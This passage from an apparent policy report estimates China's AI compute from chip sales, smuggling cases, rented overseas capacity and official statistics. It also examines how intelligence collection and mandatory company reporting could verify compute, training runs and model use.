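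Chips also appear in sales data before they are in use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips, often to a company that assembles servers, and they may not be running until weeks or months later. Estimates can also contain accounting errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from its category for remaining owners, which had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e. The error was 5% of the world total, but equal to more than a third of ChinaTalk's figure for China.

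ChinaTalk's import list contains only data-centre chips, so a count based on it misses gaming and workstation cards. Chinese companies bought more than a million such Nvidia cards in 2026 to make up for the chips they couldn't get, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

### Domestic production

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic figure, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Nine smaller companies supply the rest. Alibaba's chip arm supplies the most chips of the nine, an estimated 470,000, but these come to only about 70,000 H100e. Sales figures for some of the smallest companies stop at June 2025, and ChinaTalk leaves out other companies whose chips have no published specifications. Several of these companies plan to list their shares, and their prospectuses should improve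 the figures.

An analyst can also work forwards from the parts. Most advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output from the memory it can get:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower memory that China makes in quantity;
- 430,000 910Cs, using HBM from a stockpile of Samsung parts and from smuggling in 2025;
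- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 more 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

That makes 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. The total matches the number that the Wall Street Journal reports Huawei expects to ship, but the two figures are not independent, because half of Epoch AI's total, the 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's own plans.

The estimate depends on identifying the right bottleneck. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could produce tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend processors if it gave them all its advanced capacity. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and the latest Ascend chips contain two.) But the chips also need memory, and an analyst who ignored the limited memory supply would overestimate Huawei's production several times over, even with exact figures for SMIC's output.

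Past forecasts of Huawei's output have been too low. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) reported a target of 400,000 Ascend 910s for that year. The Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000. Foreign parts probably explain much of the difference. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had shipped more than 2 million Ascend dies to Huawei's shell companies.

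The count can also be wrong because chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest. By its specifications, a 910C is worth about 0.77 H100e, but Blablová and Rahman note that DeepSeek's tests put it at about 60% of an H100. Using the test result would cut the estimate for the 650,000 910Cs from 499,000 to 390,000 H100e.

### Smuggled chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 by multiplying the number of sellers there by the number of chips each sold. The public evidence for both numbers came largely from reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell banned chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single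 order of 2,000.

CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of results. The median result was 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval of about 17,500 to 780,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which builds on the CNAS model, gives the input ranges as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, multiply to about 120,000 chips. The range for sellers spans a factor of four and the range for sales per seller a factor of almost 60, so better data on those sales would narrow the estimate far more than a better count of sellers.

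ChinaTalk added the figures for 2024 and 2025. It counted the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, which is a little high because about a third of them were older A100s. Its own simulation for 2025 first gave a median of 240,000 H100e. After American prosecutors brought a case involving the server maker Supermicro, ChinaTalk raised that figure by 30%, to 312,000. The estimate isn't very firm, since a single indictment changed it that much.

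Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China over the two years, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Substituting this estimate for ChinaTalk's figure would raise the national total to about 3 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first looked at the export side and started with allegations from court cases and investigative journalism, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. This gave about 530,000. The second method looked at the Chinese side, using an extended version of the CNAS method, and gave about 700,000.

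The two results overlap, but some of the same chips probably appear in both. The detection rate is also little more than an educated guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI puts it anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total:

- **Supermicro.** In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company and two others over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a firm in Southeast Asia. The indictment specifies only $510 million of equipment that reached China. The defendants allegedly fooled auditors with substitute servers and transferred identification labels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*.
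- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be worth about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has shown publicly that they went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

Most other cases are much smaller. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging the export of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips under false papers naming Japan as the destination. Seventy-four of the servers, with about 600 chips at the usual eight per server, reached China.

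Customs records offer evidence even when no one is caught. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships the goods, while China records where they were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

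The same customs category covers ordinary servers, which are legal to export, so the authors looked at value per unit. Shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, a price that points to AI servers. The authors estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, or some 550,000 H100e if they were all Nvidia's B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e. These statistics are not "infallible", as the authors call them, because they can't show whether a shipment had a licence and smugglers can lie on customs forms.

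SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, but it hasn't explained how it converts chips into gigawatts. Tom's Hardware divided by the power rating of the chip alone and got 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million of the older H200s. If the 1.5 GW means IT power, which includes the rest of the server and the network, the total is roughly 720,000 B200s or 1 million H200s, based on Epoch AI's figures of about 2,080 watts per B200 and 1,472 per H200. These four results range from 1 million to 3.75 million H100e. The lower ones are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, especially since that estimate stops at the end of 2025.

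Prices are better evidence of scarcity than of quantity. Tom's Hardware reported that in late 2026 a B300 system that cost about $600,000 abroad sold for $2.8 million in China. Epoch AI had found markups of 1.5 to 2 times in the earlier cases. The rise suggests that smuggling has become harder or demand much stronger, but it doesn't show how many systems got through.

### Capacity rented abroad

Whether to count the chips a country rents abroad depends on the purpose of the estimate. Chinese companies can train models on rented chips, so these belong in an estimate of what China can build, but not in an estimate of what it would keep in a crisis, when the host country could cut off access.

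ChinaTalk listed known overseas clusters, estimated a range of sizes for each from tender documents and press reports, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty came from a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

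Company filings sometimes help identify a data centre's customers. DayOne, which runs two large data centres in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which it doesn't name but describes as a technology company with a major short-video service. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, takes this to be ByteDance. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor hold about 94% of their capacity, so the visible part of the market is fairly easy to watch.

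The invisible part could be much bigger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound starts from all the compute left after American AI companies have rented theirs, so it shows only what nobody has ruled out. The lower bound reflects reported deals and is much closer to the truth, according to the post.

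ChinaTalk's April figure may have been too high. In November the newsletter put rented capacity in large clusters at about 1.2 million H100e, and reported that sites in Johor and nearby Batam had added about 0.7 million since January. That leaves around half a million at the start of the year, compared with the April estimate of just over a million. Rentals from small clusters could account for part of the difference.

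The newsletter's view of what the chips can be used for also seems to have changed. In April, the newsletter said that delays over long-distance connections probably ruled out large-scale training. A reader objected that distance is no real barrier and that Chinese rules on exporting user data matter more. The November article counts rented clusters as a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models.

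### Retired chips

ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out or that their owners have switched off, so its total is biased upwards. The bias from chips wearing out is probably small. China lawfully bought about 218,000 H100e of foreign chips before the controls tightened in October 2023, and if all of them had been scrapped, the total would fall by about 8%. Smuggled chips may fail sooner, because Nvidia won't service them.

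### Newer totals

In October 2026 IFP estimated that China could use 4.6 million H100 equivalents and would have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). IFP put the rented share at 1 million, rising to 2.8 million. In ChinaTalk's new model, rented capacity is roughly a fifth of the total, which would imply a total nearer 6 million. Both estimates were made before or just as the US moved to restrict overseas rentals, so the 2027 forecast may already be out of date.

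Growth explains only part of the increase since April. Excluding rented capacity, ChinaTalk estimated about 1.8 million H100e inside China, while IFP estimates about 3.6 million. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would account for less than half of that difference. The rest must come from other Chinese manufacturers, new imports, more smuggling or different assumptions. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, about half of any current total still comes from the two components with the weakest evidence.

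### What the H20 does to the total

All these totals measure how fast chips can do arithmetic. By that measure an H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so China's 1.5 million H20s add only 224,000 H100e. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running trained models.

The reason is that, to produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.3 for the H100. An H20 could read a hypothetical model of 20 billion parameters, all active and one byte each, in 5 milliseconds, and an H100 could in about 6. If each chip is answering ten users at a time, the H20 can produce up to 2,000 tokens a second and the H100 up to about 1,650.

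The H100 produces more tokens a second than the H20 when there are more users, because a chip can read the parameters once for all users but must do separate arithmetic for each. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the H20's arithmetic limits it to about 7,400 tokens a second, which it reaches with 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 45 users and can reach nearly 50,000 tokens a second with 300. Long conversations favor the H20, because the chip must also read each user's earlier text from memory.

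If analysts counted by memory speed instead, the same 1.5 million H20s would equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their weight in ChinaTalk's total. The count by arithmetic speed is the better guide to training. For serving customers, the right weight is between the two and depends on the model and how many people use it at once. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* makes the general point that one aggregate figure is incomplete. A government could keep a second total for memory speed with almost no extra work, since manufacturers publish both specifications.

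### Official Chinese totals

China publishes its own figures for "intelligent computing power", in petaflops (10^15 FLOP/s) or exaflops (10^18). The industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, and the national planning commission more than 2,450 at the end of July, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Converting these figures to H100e requires knowing which number format they use, because a chip's speed depends on the format. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit rate.

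Chinese statistics of this kind usually count 16-bit operations. Dividing the June total by the H100's 16-bit rate of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second gives about 2.2 million H100e, whereas dividing by the 8-bit rate would give 1.1 million. Even with the right format, the result is approximate, because some chips gain less than others from switching to 8-bit numbers. The Ascend 910B, for example, equals 0.38 of an H100 in 16-bit work but 0.34 in 8-bit work.

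A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a government speech that gave China's total as 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That figure fits ChinaTalk's own count much better if it refers to 16-bit rather than 8-bit performance. In 16-bit terms it equals 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for all chips inside China. In 8-bit terms it equals 800,000, which is below even the low end of ChinaTalk's range for lawful imports and domestic production alone.

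It is less clear which chips the officials count. Capacity rented in Malaysia presumably falls outside a total for China. Owners of smuggled chips might prefer not to declare them, although selling such chips isn't illegal in China. The agencies may also be counting different things, since their figures imply growth of 265 exaflops in July, compared with an average of about 100 a month over the previous six months. The Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a separate series from the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur, which projects 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025. That puts 2025 at about 1,370 exaflops, 14% below the figure in the speech.

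Local totals need another check, because a figure for Horinger may cover the whole development area, while Cottier and Bye estimated only Huawei's campus there. Their estimate of 81,000 H100e equals about 80,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision or 160,000 at 8-bit. If officials announced 120,000 petaflops (an invented figure) at 16-bit precision, that would suggest that the campus estimate was too low or that other companies' data centres held about a third of the area's compute. At 8-bit precision, the same total would be about 61,000 H100e, less than Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei alone.

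## Looking for what is hidden by covert collection

Open evidence is weakest where an owner has something to hide, as with smuggled chips, and it rarely shows which chips a building holds. Covert collection can sometimes fill these gaps directly. A genuine copy of a data centre's inventory would show the number and type of its chips, and an engineer in the right team could describe a model the company has never released.

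The accuracy of these methods is hard to judge because intelligence agencies don't publish error rates. Outside researchers have estimated some physical limits on detection. Otherwise, the best evidence comes from official inquiries into how agencies misjudged weapons programmes.

### Human sources

People inside an organisation can report on compute, architecture and processing volume. A technician can identify the chips in a server, a researcher knows the design of the model in training, and whoever runs the company's service knows how many tokens it handles. Some also know the company's plans and could warn of new construction months before builders clear any land.

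Fairly few people are worth watching. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to leading AI models, chip design or chip manufacture, and suggests checking that none of them has joined a secret national project. A halt in publishing can reveal such a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the United States was working on a bomb. A lack of publications is a weaker clue in AI, because companies already keep most of their technical work to themselves.

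Spies can also reach equipment through data centres that several companies share. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) estimate that more than 90% of public data centres rent space to several companies side by side, and that these buildings hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Local contractors constantly swap servers in them. Shah and Feldman worry about Chinese spies reaching American equipment, but American agencies presumably have similar opportunities where Chinese companies rent space. A campus with a single owner, such as Horinger, is harder to enter.

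Recruiting a good source can take years, and no agency can count on having one in the right company when a question comes up. Errors in what sources report are also hard to quantify. A technician who has seen one hall may guess at the other three, and a paid informant may invent material to keep getting paid.

### Interception and computer intrusion

Intercepted messages are most useful for learning what a company has ordered and what it intends to do. Companies order chips and transformers before installing them, so the orders can reveal a site's size early. An agency that already has access to a channel may learn of a change within hours. But encryption hides the content of much of the traffic, leaving only a record of who contacted whom and how much data they exchanged, which is a poor guide to how many tokens a company processes. Readable messages can also be inaccurate. If a company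 exaggerates its chip count in a subsidy application, an agency that intercepts the application gets the same inflated figure.

An intelligence agency that breaks into a company's computers can copy the company's own records. The inventory lists its chips, a model's configuration file gives its total and active parameter counts, and usage logs record tokens per day. No other covert method is likely to provide all three so exactly. But the copies start to go out of date immediately, and the agency may lose access whenever the company replaces a system.

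Intrusions can be quick. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-driven hacking tool whose users had in some cases gained privileged access to a network in less than three hours, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Breaking into an AI laboratory that expects foreign spies should take much longer.

### Images and heat

In 2019 President Trump posted a classified American photograph of an Iranian launch site. Independent analysts estimated its resolution at about 10 centimetres, about three times as sharp as the commercial images that analysts use to count cooling fans. Images this sharp would improve measurements of cooling equipment but give no direct evidence of the chips or a model's architecture.

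Infrared sensors can help show whether a building is in use. According to *Mechanisms*, a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly and need constant cooling. If suitable satellites are in place and skies are clear, an agency could check a known site within days. The agency's estimate of IT power should be at least as good as Epoch AI's, which is usually within a factor of 1.4. Like a chip count, that estimate sets only an upper limit on processing volume.

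Finding an unknown site is harder, and the chance of success depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to conceal them. They base this on a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

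A high detection rate is also of limited use if there are too many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a program examines 500,000 large buildings, five of which are secret data centres. If it finds all five but wrongly flags 1% of the others, analysts have 5,005 buildings to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming what they find with other evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues similarly treat satellite images as most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest looking at suppliers' documents, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides its chips.

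### The electricity that 100,000 chips need

An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 12,500 such servers and so draws about 130 MW, as much as roughly 120,000 American homes. Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling and other overhead would bring the total to between 155 and 180 MW.

A load that size is hard to miss on a grid. It needs a high-voltage connection and a substation, and the grid operator has to plan for it well before the site opens. Once the site is running, its load appears in the utility's records as a high, nearly flat line, whereas most commercial buildings use far more electricity by day than by night. An agency with access to those records could learn of the site before it opens and see the load the day it starts.

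A constant electrical load doesn't prove that a site is used for AI, because aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW.

Even an exact power reading does not give an exact chip count. Suppose an agency learns that a site draws an average of 150 MW from the grid (an invented figure). Typical sites use 60% to 80% of their power capacity, and between a sixth and almost a third of that capacity goes to overhead. The site's IT power capacity is then between 134 and 208 MW. With Horinger's mix of Huawei chips, that implies 64,000 to 100,000 H100e. With the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2, it implies 158,000 to 246,000. A human source who could identify the chips' manufacturer would reduce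 the uncertainty from a factor of almost four to about 1.6.

Grid data is a better guide to Chinese sites with domestic chips than to those with smuggled ones, because domestic chips need more power for the same computing capacity. To provide the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, Huawei's chips at Horinger would need about 210 MW of IT power, while the chips in Colossus 2 would need about 85 MW.

Utility records are less useful when a site generates its own power, because they don't include that power. *Mechanisms* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and concludes that covert generation on this scale may be possible. An agency would then have to look for fuel deliveries, exhaust or heat. On-site generation isn't suspicious in itself. xAI's Memphis site, for example, has gas turbines. Capacity spread over many small sites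 is generally harder to detect than the same capacity in one place.

### Underground construction

Intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. According to *Mechanisms*, these sensors alone may not distinguish a data centre from other underground projects, such as a railway or a military bunker.

The United States had this difficulty with Fordow, the uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. American officials had watched the site for years before President Obama revealed it in September 2009. A senior official said at a White House briefing that day that such a facility could have had several uses early in construction, and that they had waited until its purpose was undeniable. Identifying an underground data centre would similarly require other evidence, such as its power supply, its waste heat or a report from someone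 inside.

### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state is actively hiding its facilities, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also use ownership records to set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. If each counts as one H100e, a million chips would nearly match the capacity of Colossus 2, so the limit rules out very little.

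Whether this matters depends on the rule a state wants to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, a hidden site of 10,000 H100e would exceed that limit in about two days. Satellites and grid data can't enforce such a rule alone, and the proposal also calls for supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting and inspections. *Mechanisms* argues for tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding buildings. Such tracking would do little about chips already in unknown hands, and intelligence agencies would still have to find those.

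### What is known of American practice

American agencies say little in public about their collection on Chinese AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community's threat assessment of March 2026 devotes little more than a page to AI and offers policymakers further information only in a classified setting. According to The Cipher Brief, it also warns that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies increasingly describe AI in strategic as well as technical terms. Asked about Chinese espionage late in 2026, Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and said he thought the Americans were better at it.

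The House Intelligence Committee's hearing on 21 July 2026 was mostly about defence against spying. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, testified that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at the companies that build leading models. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterterrorism after 2001 had taken resources away from tracking Chinese spying. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, recalled that the government had failed to connect information held by different institutions before the September 11 attacks. Gizmodo found this testimony in the committee's August report, which also urges the agencies to adopt advanced AI themselves. None of this shows how well the agencies understand Chinese laboratories.

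The CIA created a mission centre for China and another for technology in 2021. In 2026, IFP recommended going further, with a joint NSA, CIA and FBI organisation for Chinese technology targets that would have one leadership, one location and shared computer systems. Analysts across the agencies would have access to all the raw intercepts and human-source reports on those targets, and private AI specialists would help interpret them. The analysts would warn senior officials when Chinese AI posed an imminent risk, companies evaded export controls or anyone broke a commitment on risk management. IFP also asked the agencies to find out where foreign competitors hold large amounts of compute and how they use it. The White House would order much of this in a classified memorandum, so the public might never learn whether it had done so.

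### Accusations and proven cases

Most of the public evidence of AI espionage concerns China spying on the United States, and its quality varies widely. One case has gone to trial. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. As an employee, he had been able to copy, without breaking into anything, thousands of pages on Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them. A former CIA officer told senators in April that Ding had used the technology to build a company (Fox News, *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*).

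Other claims have less behind them:

- **Distillation.** The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse Chinese companies of systematically collecting the outputs of American models to train their own, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. This is a formal accusation by three agencies, but no court has tested it.
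- **Nvidia's chief executive.** News reports allege that a suspected Chinese operative targeted Jensen Huang. Nvidia's board has opened an investigation and says it has no reason to believe that secrets were compromised, and China denies the allegations. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that evidence of an attempted operation isn't evidence of stolen technology.
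- **Intrusions at US agencies.** Officials suspect China-linked hackers of breaking into systems connected to the CIA and FBI. One was an unclassified CIA system for analysing open-source intelligence. The FBI's alert about ARTEX did not publicly attribute these breaches to China, which denies involvement.

A government that treats such accusations as proven can misjudge its rival's abilities. If American officials assumed that a strong Chinese model was mostly copied, they might underestimate what its developers could do without American models to copy from.

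### The record on concealed weapons programmes

Before the Gulf War of 1991, American intelligence missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* summary report (Keaney and Cohen, 1993) records that the target list had two nuclear sites when the bombing began. Inspectors later found more than 20. American analysts had failed to recognise a uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya, partly because it used a method from the 1940s that they considered obsolete. David Kay, who led inspections in Iraq, describes the plant's power supply in *Denial and Deception Practices of WMD Proliferators* (1995). The plant drew on a 150 MW substation, large enough to supply the servers for 100,000 H100s, but the substation was several kilometres away, so the site itself showed little sign of heavy power use.

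The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for longer. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them, much of it in institutes that looked civilian. Western agencies had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. They grasped the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

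In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991, and it found no stockpiles of the other weapons. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that almost all the intelligence on mobile biological laboratories had come from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts had also concluded that activity was growing at suspected chemical sites because they saw certain lorries there more often, but this was because satellites had been photographing the sites more often. Analysts were readier to believe the worst because they remembered underestimating Iraq in 1991.

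As with the lorries, an agency that doubles its coverage of Chinese data centres will probably find more of them, even if China builds no new ones.

Like these programmes, AI depends on specialised equipment and a limited number of experts, and permitted and forbidden work can take place in the same building, as they did in the Soviet institutes. But nuclear and biological work can leave physical traces for inspectors to sample, while a training run leaves none on the chips once they move to another job. A state could also start a prohibited training run in an existing data centre on the day it decided to, whereas it might need years to build an enrichment plant.

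Iraq had no reason to show anyone its enrichment work, but AI companies usually want customers, so they release models. Analysts can use each release to check whether their secret sources had described the model correctly. This works less well for a purely military project.

### What an agency needs

The United States already has satellites, the most visible part of the infrastructure. Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for the national intelligence programme in the 2024 financial year, but there is no public figure for how much of that is spent on intelligence about foreign AI.

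Suitable analysts may be in shorter supply than satellites. The work needs people who read technical Chinese, know enough machine learning to understand a stolen configuration file, and can obtain a security clearance. AI companies compete for the same machine-learning skills and can pay far more, so IFP's suggestion of hiring private specialists is sensible. The analysts also need secure buildings and computers that keep classified material off ordinary networks. IFP's plan to give many more analysts access to raw reports would help them spot connections between reports, but would also increase the damage one disloyal employee could do.

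An agency's legal authority depends on whom it is watching and where. In the United States, Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection abroad, while surveillance of people inside the country generally needs a court order. American law does not protect a source in China, where a revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers any documents or data related to national security. Even someone who collects business information there may be at risk.

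### The costs of secrecy and discovery

Secret estimates get less scrutiny than published ones. ChinaTalk's readers could challenge its chip count and offer new evidence, but outside experts can't do the same for a classified figure. Publishing the evidence may expose a source, and the evidence may still be wrong. In February 2003, for example, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played intercepted conversations and showed satellite images to the UN Security Council to argue that Iraq had banned weapons.

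Covert collection can get sources killed. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Rebuilding a network of sources takes years, and during that time the agency may know much less than its political leaders assume.

A rival can also plant false information. IFP recommends that American agencies and AI companies mislead industrial spies, and Chinese laboratories could do the same to American spies. A false inventory that overstated China's stock of chips might frighten Washington into speeding up, while one that understated it might hide a breach of an agreement. Analysts can best protect against this by comparing the inventory with something the laboratory can't easily alter, such as the site's cooling equipment or a supplier's delivery records.

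If the target discovers the operation, the consequences depend on the method. States largely accept satellite surveillance. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and an agreement on AI could include a similar clause. Other methods cause more diplomatic trouble. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the US secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing by about four months.

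Computer intrusion carries the greatest risk of escalation, because the access needed to copy a laboratory's records may also be enough to sabotage its training runs. A Chinese company that found American software in its network could not reliably tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. The discovery could also disrupt the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September 2026.

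## Getting figures from companies

A government can lawfully get from companies in its territory much of the information a spy would try to steal. This information is spread across several kinds of company, and none of the American or European rules described below covers all three of compute, architecture and processing volume.

### Who knows what

Chipmakers know what they have sold and to whom. Because a few factories make virtually all advanced chips, Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Chipmakers know less about what happens to chips after the first sale, as Nvidia found with Megaspeed's missing chips.

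Suppliers of cooling units, transformers and generators know the capacity of the equipment they delivered. Without their figures, analysts estimate it from the size of the fans. The owner of a data centre knows its IT power and who its tenants are, but may not know which chips a tenant has installed.

Cloud firms, which rent out computing, know who their customers are and how much each one uses. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), customers have to specify the number and type of chips and the rental period. The firms also measure network traffic and electricity use to keep their equipment running, and some record how busy each chip is. Cloud firms don't collect customers' code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that such records are enough to work out whether a job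 is training or inference and how much compute it uses.

A cloud firm's bills alone give a rough figure for how much computing a customer has used. At 30% utilisation, an H100 does about 2.1 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 47 million chip-hours. If the firm charged $2 per chip-hour, for example, the customer would owe $94 million. No cloud firm would overlook an account that size, although it might not know that the customer was training a single model.

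Cloud records don't cover companies that train on their own chips, as Google, Meta and SpaceX can. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that large technology companies could keep the same records of their internal computing use.

Only the developer reliably knows a model's architecture and how many tokens it was trained on. Whoever runs the model knows its processing volume. Hundreds of companies could be running an openly published model, and the developer may not know their total volume.

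### What a reporting form could ask for

The form below is an illustration, and no government uses it. It has fourteen fields, split among the companies that hold the facts.

| Field | Unit | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, by model | Number | Chipmaker |
| Buyer, end user and delivery address | Names and address | Chipmaker |
| Chips installed, by model | Number | Data-centre owner or tenant |
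| IT power, and average power drawn | MW | Data-centre owner |
| Tenants | Name and share of IT power | Data-centre owner |
| Customer and its ultimate owner | Legal names | Cloud firm |
| Computing used, by chip model and site | Chip-hours | Cloud firm |
| Largest group of chips working together | Number | Cloud firm |
| Training compute, with the method of estimation | FLOP, to two significant figures | Developer |
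| Total and active parameters | Number | Developer |
| Training tokens | Number | Developer |
| Kinds of data the model reads and produces | List | Developer |
| Tokens read and written, by model | Tokens a day, monthly average | Whoever runs the model |
| Split between training, experiments and inference | % of chip-hours | Whoever runs the model |

The thresholds should follow from what the government wants to catch:

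- **Chip sales:** 100 data-centre chips to one buyer in a quarter. The smuggling vendors quoted earlier described orders of 200 or 300 chips.
- **Data centres:** 1 MW of IT power, or roughly 1,000 H100e. Satellites become reliable only at about ten times that size.
- **Cloud customers:** 500,000 H100e-hours in a quarter, which about 230 H100s would use if they ran without a break. At 30% utilisation that comes to roughly 10^24 FLOP.
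- **Developers:** 10^25 FLOP for one model, the European threshold. A company that runs models would report tokens if it used more than 500,000 H100e-hours a quarter for inference.

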